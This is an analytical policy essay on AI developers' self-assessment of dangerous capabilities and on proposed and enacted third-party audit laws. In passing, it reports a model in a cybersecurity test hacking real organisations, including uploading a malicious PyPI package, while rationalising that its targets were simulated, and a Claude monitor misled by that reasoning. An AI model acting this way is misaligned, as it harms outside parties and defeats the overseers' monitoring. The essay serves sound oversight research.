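They conclude that someone independent must make the assessment.

On balance, developers have a financial incentive to release their models, although some of their interests favor withholding them. A disaster would drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, and a developer may even gain publicity by calling a model too powerful to release. But sales begin at once, while a disaster is unlikely after any one release and would mostly hurt other people.

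Some of the best evidence of biased judgment comes from inside Anthropic. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. GovAI explains that the pressure arose because declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

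Relying on developers to assess themselves is a serious problem for automatic legal responses, because the harsher the consequence, the more a developer gains by finding that its model is just below the threshold. If a law automatically suspended deployment based on a developer's own assessment, that assessment would become less reliable.

### Concealment, motivated reasoning and blind spots

The remedy for a wrong self-assessment depends on why it is wrong. The developer may be hiding a danger it knows about, its staff may have talked themselves into a convenient answer, or nobody may have thought to look for the danger.

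Whistleblower protections and penalties work best against deliberate concealment. SB 53 has both, and it also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Inspectors who can demand the original test records would help too.

Motivated reasoning is harder to punish than fraud because nobody has lied. Suppose the law restricts any model that succeeds at 50% or more of a set of hacking tasks, and a thorough test would give 56%. The testers have to choose a time limit, a set of tools, a number of attempts and a way of grading partial success, and each choice can move the score by about 2.5 points. If they make all four choices in the company's favor, the model scores about 46% and stays on the market, even though they could defend each choice. The remedy is to set the test conditions before anyone sees a result, and to have someone with no stake in the outcome interpret the results.

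Developers can miss problems even when they are honestly trying to find them. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. An auditor who only worked through Anthropic's own checklist could easily have missed it too. Finding such gaps requires testers who use different methods, and their independence from the company matters less.

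### Ratings of the safety frameworks

If companies' safety frameworks were precise, outsiders could at least check whether developers had followed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

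Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards against the risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks to look for | 16% | 47% |
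| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

These scores rate what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A low score therefore isn't evidence that a company tests dishonestly.

The details support the premise about internal safeguards, because many companies have promised hardly any. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so a company could keep its promise without taking them.

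For its more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while the other five received a D or worse. No company scored above a C+ overall. These grades and SaferAI's percentages come from different methods, so comparing them can't show whether the frameworks improved over the half year.

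The index also describes how weak internal checks can be. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Such a committee may still change minds, but it can't stop a chief executive who is determined to launch.

### Tests that fell short of the promise

Gallagher writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project. Her clearest example is xAI, which published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework prohibited deployment of any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

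xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. It may really have been more honest, or xAI may have adjusted it until it passed. The score can't distinguish the two, which is a general weakness of thresholds that a company both sets and measures.

The case against Google is less certain. In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that Google had run further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that users had already been using this model without knowing it. Google may well have tested the update properly, but it published nothing at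 the time that let anyone check.

OpenAI and the same watchdog disagreed about what a sentence in OpenAI's own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework "ambiguous". OpenAI took it to mean that a model rated "High" for hacking needed extra safeguards against misaligned behavior only if it could also work independently for long periods. The company believed the model couldn't do so, but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but the company wrote the rule, discovered the ambiguity around the time of release and resolved it in its own favor.

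These cases show that self-assessment sometimes fails, but not how often, because they come from a group that looks for violations and nobody has counted how often companies test exactly as promised.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and too badly framed to establish much. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, an error that happened to favor the company. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

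A later disagreement concerned the threshold in Anthropic's policy at which AI makes the company's progress twice as fast as before. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version, where its central estimate was just below two but it called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

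METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thinks it already had. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the confidential evidence.

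Anthropic's public statement accurately reported its central estimate but left out the doubt around it, which was crucial for a threshold of two. The omission looks much more like motivated reasoning than concealment, especially since Anthropic gave METR the confidential version.

### When companies report against themselves

Companies sometimes act against their commercial interest. OpenAI paused some internal work when it judged that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking, and it had earlier applied strict biological safeguards to GPT-5 without proof that the model needed them. Developers also know things outsiders don't, such as how they trained the model, how earlier versions behaved and which test results look odd.

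Anthropic has published the most detailed self-criticism. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident.

In all four cases, the model was told in its instructions it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

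In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. In September the company withdrew this explanation, which had relied mainly on what the models wrote. Its researchers had shown each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

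The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to the upload. When they strengthened the evidence that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it went ahead about as often, in roughly 45% of reruns. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped that upload. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned its way to a convenient answer and acted recklessly.

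The report contains several admissions that a company protecting its image might have left out. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. The company also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one with extra training tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls the choice a mistake.

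This decision illustrates the conflict-of-interest argument better than any of the watchdog's cases. The test result was ambiguous, and the company chose the more appealing product. It had an honest reason, since weak evidence suggested that the extra training made the model lazy. But a reviewer with nothing to sell would have had less reason to make the same choice.

### What an outsider could confirm

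Some of Anthropic's September findings are open to checking, and others depend on the company's word.

| Finding | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 disregarded signs that its targets were real | Much of it, because Anthropic published the transcript |
| PyPI removed the package within an hour | PyPI could confirm it; Anthropic first wrote 90 minutes and corrected the figure |
| Newer models take harmful actions less often | Partly, by running similar tests on those models |
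| An internal model stopped when it realized its target was real | Only with the company's transcripts |
| A search of 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe | Only with the company's transcripts |

The last finding is the most reassuring and the hardest to verify. An automatic filter reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again. But Anthropic reports that one of its monitoring systems, which relies on another Claude model, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with that reasoning included and about 50% without it. A Claude model checking another Claude model may miss the same problems.

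Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. Staff found the missing transcripts in August because they were assembling material for an outside investigation by METR, which had not yet examined those records. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

OpenAI's investigation went similarly. Greenblatt and two METR staff members first planned to spend two days at the company. METR (2026) records that OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about how it had compiled the data and whether the data were complete. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that, before the outside review, people believed only one or two agents had taken part.

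Outside assessors don't always do better, though. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 difficult software tasks through an API, a remote connection to the model, with a little extra information from Anthropic. The tasks weren't hard enough to show the limit of what the model could do. METR later got deep access for its study of research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), so readers who trusted METR over Anthropic still couldn't check METR's reasoning.

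### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers have assessed their own products under a regulator's supervision for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design, but it lets a unit of the manufacturer's employees do much of the work on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, and the FAA relies on their findings. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated most of the detailed approvals to Boeing's unit, including work on the safety assessments of MCAS, a new flight-control system.

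MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The system relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing made it much more powerful during development. A faulty reading could therefore force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed all 346 people on board, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide for 20 months, NBC Bay Area reports.

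The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the process was inadequate. The FAA had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. An audit that checked only whether everyone had followed the rules could have approved the aircraft.

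All three ways of getting an assessment wrong seem to have played a part at Boeing. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them. In a 2016 internal survey obtained by House committee investigators, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did FAA work reported undue pressure. Boeing's engineers also assumed that pilots would recognize an MCAS failure and react within seconds, which may have been an honest mistake.

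In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The new law requires the FAA to approve the members of a manufacturer's unit and penalizes managers who interfere with their work. It also prohibits the FAA from delegating findings about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. Two months later, the Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* made 14 further recommendations and said it was still "not clear" that the FAA could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit.

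Boeing most resembles AI developers in that it understood its aircraft better than the regulator did and was racing a rival. But the oversight that failed at Boeing was stricter than California's SB 53. The FAA had detailed safety standards, specific people who answered to it, and the power to refuse certification. SB 53 lets developers write their own standards and doesn't require anyone's approval.

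The comparison is weaker as an argument against self-assessment itself. The inspector general also notes the FAA's excellent safety record over many years, during which manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work. Two crashes of one model can't show that government engineers would have done better overall. But aviation had mature tests and a long record of accidents to learn from, so delegation may have worked for reasons that don't yet apply to AI.

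### Replacing self-assessment or checking it

The first two premises are sound, though the bias usually consists of developers reading doubtful evidence in their own favor. The third is mostly right, because internal committees and policies help only as long as leadership lets them. The fourth depends on how much access the outsider has. An outsider with a few dozen tasks and little inside information may learn less than the developer already knows, while one with the original records can find errors that the developer missed or preferred not to see.

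Developers should keep testing their models, because they know the most and can start earliest, and a law that relied only on outsiders would lose evidence like Anthropic's reruns. But the developer shouldn't make the finding that triggers the legal response. An independent body should approve the test conditions in advance, see all the results, run some tests of its own, and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

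How independent the assessor should be depends on the legal response. If crossing a threshold only requires a company to publish a report, self-assessment with penalties for false statements may be good enough. If crossing it leads to suspension, the developer has too much to lose to judge fairly whether it has crossed.

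## Independent third-party audits

Lawmakers who want someone other than the developer to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold have to choose between a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, and an independent risk evaluation, which assesses how dangerous the model is. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model on 50 hacking tasks that are far too easy. A compliance auditor would confirm that the developer ran all 50 and report no problem, while a risk evaluator would notice that the tasks were too easy and try harder ones.

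The law also has to make the auditor independent, which depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, and who receives the report. A developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient even if no one asks it to be. Even an auditor with no money at stake is of little use if it sees only what the developer selects. If the report goes only to the developer, the developer may not disclose bad findings.

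### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large frontier developer will have to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The compute and revenue thresholds for qualifying are the same as in SB 53.

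This duty is strictly automatic, but the company's size and training compute trigger it. An alarming test result or a serious incident does not bring the audit forward.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The act requires developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and apply safeguards, but it doesn't specify where the thresholds should be, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The law firm Cooley, however, expects auditors to examine whether safeguards work, according to its briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A demanding auditor might do so when assessing internal controls, but the act doesn't clearly require it.

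The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has more detailed rules on auditor independence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever the developer has published. The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the attorney general and the state emergency management agency. Those officials can ask for access to the full report, but the developer may redact that too.

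The ban on fees that depend on the findings removes the most blatant conflict of interest but leaves a bigger one. An auditor still gets paid if its report is harsh, but nothing in the text stops the developer from hiring a friendlier firm the next year.

Developers who skip the audit face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. An audit that finds violations doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but the attorney general could sue over them.

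### Massachusetts: an evaluation every 120 days

On July 24, 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed much stronger AI rules as part of a $575 million economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The key amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), copies the Illinois compliance audit almost word for word and adds a separate risk evaluation at least once every 120 days.

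The evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk from the developer's models, considering the models' capabilities, the likely threats and the safeguards. It would also examine whether the models can automate AI research. The developer would have to publish its own risk report at least every 180 days, covering internal models that are materially more capable than any it has released. The evaluator would have to state where it disagreed with that report.

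Under the two schedules, a developer that publishes risk reports less often can need more evaluations. It must hire an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report. If it published reports only every 180 days, one evaluation after each would leave gaps of at least 150 days, so it would need an extra one in between, or about four a year. If it published a report every 120 days, it would need three.

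The amendment gives the evaluator access to the developer's most capable models and a right to ask questions, which the developer must reasonably answer. The evaluator publishes its own report within 30 days of delivering it, so the developer can't delay or rewrite it. The public version may contain redactions.

The amendment is weaker on who chooses and pays the evaluator. The developer still picks the evaluator and pays it at market rates, unless the attorney general arranges public or pooled funding. But the evaluator must not depend financially on the developer, and must send the attorney general a signed statement of its funding and its other work for the company. The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on whether they had found real problems before. Lenient evaluators would then risk their reputations much more than they do under the Illinois audit.

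Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. A developer could ignore a bad finding at the risk of bad publicity and a lawsuit, as under OpenAI's blueprint for federal evaluations.

These rules are not law and may never be. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House passed its own version of the package 148 to 2 without any AI provisions. Six legislators have been negotiating a compromise since July 30, including Senator Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules (Section 164 of the Senate's final text). The package was still stalled on December 3 and will lapse unless both chambers pass a common version by January 5, 2027. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, would also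 have to agree. The amendment would start both the audit and the evaluations on January 1, four days before the chambers' deadline, so a compromise would probably need a later start date.

### Anthropic and OpenAI on Massachusetts

Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", Ryan reports. OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

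OpenAI would prefer every state to follow Illinois. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that inconsistent rules don't make anyone safer. "It just means confusion," he said. He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. OpenAI also warns that the reviews would slow the release of models that could defend against cyberattacks.

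The warning about delay is weaker than it sounds, because the amendment doesn't make an evaluation a condition of release. A developer could launch a defensive model the day it was ready and have someone evaluate it later. The evaluations would still take up staff time, and a company might hold a model back for fear of a bad report. But if it does so because it expects an independent expert to find the model dangerous, the delay roughly serves the rule's purpose.

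Fowler's comparison with cars is a good one, but it supports his opponents' argument. A quick inspection is enough for a car because engineers have known for decades which parts fail, and manufacturers don't replace the engine every two months.

OpenAI's better argument is that the rules should be uniform. If ten states each required their own evaluation on their own schedule, the same few experts would repeat one another's work. States could avoid most of this duplication by accepting an evaluation done for another state, as long as it met the stricter of the two states' standards.

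Both companies have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and lets METR review parts of them, so the Massachusetts rules would be less of a burden for it than for most of its rivals. OpenAI's duties are light now and would become heavy. On the merits, Anthropic seems to be right, because a yearly check of whether a company followed its own rules can't show the public whether a model is dangerous.

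### California: a registry now, resident evaluators later

California has started by creating a framework for third-party AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organizations", according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on both SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and prohibits anyone outside it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the same source. An earlier version of SB 813 defined audits to include both checks against state law and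 assessments against an "advanced safety standard", as the California Assembly's *SB 813* analysis shows.

AB 1405 deals with conflicts of interest more thoroughly than Illinois does. According to a digest of the bill on CalMatters, it bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing, and from auditing where some other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. The job rule matters in this field because a skilled tester's most likely next employer is a company whose models they test.

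The ASSURE Act (AB 1) would widen SB 53's reporting rule and, unlike SB 53, have the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers, according to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office. The bill is the only one of these measures that would take the choice of evaluator away from the company. It defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whereas SB 53 and the Illinois act use revenue. It would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory that trains powerful models but sells nothing.

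An evaluator who works on site can notice things that a visitor would miss, such as an experiment that goes wrong and that nobody mentions in the quarterly report. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face without connecting them, and a resident evaluator might have asked more questions. The usual worry is that evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day will come to share their views. To prevent this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed inspectors at power plants, moves them to another site after some years. The bank examiners who supervised Silicon Valley Bank saw the trouble but did not act in time, a failure that closer observation would not have prevented.

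PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) calls the evaluators "auditors", but the bill as introduced appears to give them the broader job of independent oversight. The bill's effect will depend heavily on details such as who pays the evaluators and whether the company can exclude them from meetings.

### How much an audit can establish

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. One may have read the company's documents, while the other has rerun the tests and questioned the staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to mark this difference, and the auditor takes less on trust at higher levels.

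| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company; the conclusions mostly concern one particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements; covers risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
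| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Direct checks of many more claims; at AAL-4, enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to the model's internal workings, details of training, records of how the company allocates its computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor can use the computing records to check, for example, whether the company is running a large model it hasn't disclosed.

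The Illinois audit is hard to place on this scale because it covers controls across the company, as AAL-2 does, but doesn't require the auditor to test any models. The Massachusetts evaluation is closer to AAL-2 throughout, but neither would let an auditor rule out deception.

If an auditor with modest access finds that a model is dangerous, the finding is probably sound, because developers have little reason to fake evidence against themselves. Only a clean result needs the higher assurance levels. A law could therefore let a finding of danger at AAL-1 trigger a restriction, and require a clean result at AAL-2 or better to lift it.

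Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. A developer can change a model's safeguards the week after an auditor approves them, so each finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. They recommend deep periodic audits for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents. Neither Illinois nor Massachusetts would require an extra audit after an incident, and adding that requirement would be a fairly cheap way to base the timing of audits on danger as well as on a fixed schedule.

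Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that would conduct the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. But probably few other people know enough to write such a paper.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have a serious objection to giving outside auditors access to their models. A frontier model's weights may represent billions of dollars of work, and storing a copy on an auditor's server creates another opportunity for theft. The auditor also learns how the company trains its models, and may soon work for a competitor.

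Auditors can often avoid taking copies by working on the company's premises. The Illinois text lets the developer require this, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality. Massachusetts allows the same restrictions but requires them to be "reasonable", which is useful because an auditor who may not take notes can hardly document a complicated failure. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarize material that no outsider may read. It also notes that companies already show their financial records to auditors and possible buyers, and hire hackers to test their defenses. The comparison is fair for trade secrets but weaker for model weights, which, unlike financial records, could help someone build a weapon if they leaked.

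Publishing a report that explains exactly how an evaluator got past a model's safeguards would help criminals, so some redaction is necessary. But redaction can also hide embarrassing findings, and readers can't tell why something was removed, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment. The Massachusetts amendment sensibly requires the evaluator to state publicly whether the redactions in the developer's risk report were appropriate and how much they mattered. In Illinois, the developer describes and justifies its own redactions.

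Cooley also warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. For the public, helping regulators find problems is much of the purpose of an audit. The public would be worse off, though, if companies responded by writing less down, because auditors can't examine unrecorded discussions.

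### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the existing one.

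Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Engineers from independent technical institutions then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the difference did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

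Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. This was a modest drop on average, and most of it came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Honest reports seem to have worked because a regulator with the power to punish plants read them.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
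|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Plant | Random assignment | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Plant | Central pool, fixed fee | Developer | Developer, unless the state arranges other funding |
| Who rechecks the auditor's work | No routine recheck | Independent engineers, on a random sample | No routine recheck | No routine recheck, but the attorney general may rate evaluators |

Under the Illinois audit, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, as plants did in the Gujarat system that failed. There are still reasons to expect the Illinois audit to do better. Five or so famous companies get far more attention than hundreds of chemical and textile plants, and their auditors have to publish their methods and sign their names. An AI auditor that missed a disaster would lose its business. But Arthur Andersen also had a reputation to protect, and it still approved Enron's books.

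The experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, because the plants under the new system got all the changes together. Its repeat measurements also relied on a physical quantity, the amount of dust coming out of a chimney. An AI auditor's judgment that a model poses a "low" risk can't be checked against a comparable physical measurement. A second team could still rerun some of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and budget, and see whether it got similar scores. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of US accounting firms. The new body's inspections could include such reruns.

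### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City already requires audits of AI software that screens job applicants. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, prohibits employers from using such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

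The audit consists mainly of calculating the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool without violating that law.

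Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Each employer decides whether its own tool does, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

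Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits for *Auditing Work*. The researchers blamed industry lobbying for a definition so narrow that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors had great trouble getting data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

Enforcement was also weak. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) reviewed the city agency responsible. The agency had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

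The problem of scope should be much smaller for frontier AI. A company can't easily hide that it has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and earned $500 million, and if one of five developers publishes no audit, reporters will notice. The problems with access and qualifications carry over more directly, as does the lack of a pass mark. Illinois, Massachusetts and New York City all rely on publicity to improve behavior after a bad result, whereas in Gujarat the polluters that improved most were those that expected a penalty.

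### Who could do the work

Few outside organizations have tested frontier models in depth, and most specialize in one kind of risk. METR focuses on how well models work on their own and whether they can speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio tests knowledge useful for biological weapons, and Irregular, a for-profit security company, tests hacking. Governments have their own teams, including CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The Massachusetts amendment accommodates this specialization by letting a developer divide an evaluation among several organizations.

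Evaluating the large developers would take roughly eight to ten full-time teams. This estimate assumes five developers that each need three or four evaluations a year, with one team for each of three kinds of risk: weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes that a model commits on its own, and loss of control. That makes 45 to 60 assignments a year. The estimate also assumes that each assignment lasts eight weeks, the initial period for which Anthropic gave METR wide access, and that a team works 46 weeks a year. The existing organizations might manage this work if they dropped their other research, but that would be unwise because that research produces the tests.

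Illinois will find auditors more easily because its audit is mostly a check of documents and controls, which large accounting firms already know how to do. The Senate's text also allows a firm to qualify by bringing in outside experts on AI safety. The danger is that such firms will report only on paperwork. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those were developed for financial statements and don't cover how to test whether a model can make a pathogen.

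The California Chamber of Commerce cited the lack of standards in opposing AB 1405. Its representative called the registry "premature" and said it would encourage audits of "inconsistent or questionable" quality, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. The objection has some force, because being on a state list looks like an endorsement. But auditing standards usually come from people doing audits, so they might never be finished if audits have to wait for them. SB 813's working groups are a reasonable compromise, if they finish before Illinois's first audits in 2028.

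States are also trying to increase the supply of AI auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license them, according to the Transparency Coalition. New York is opening a testing center at Binghamton University that will also train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). Training new researchers takes years, so neither effort will help much before 2028.

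Existing evaluators have different financial ties to developers. Commercial testers sell their services to the companies whose models they test. METR relies mainly on donations, and its stated policy in 2025 was to take no payment from developers for evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and computing credits. As long as access is voluntary, even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the developer's goodwill, because a company that dislikes one report can decline to cooperate on the next. A legal duty to give access would remove part of that dependence, but some would remain wherever the company could choose a different evaluator.

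There are so few frontier developers that ordinary commercial independence is nearly impossible for evaluators. A financial auditor with hundreds of clients can lose one with little effect on its income, but an evaluator that works for two of the five frontier developers gets perhaps half its income from each. The Massachusetts amendment forbids auditors from depending financially on the developer, yet the same subsection allows the developer to pay for the audit. Read strictly, the ban might disqualify most of the specialists needed to do the audits.

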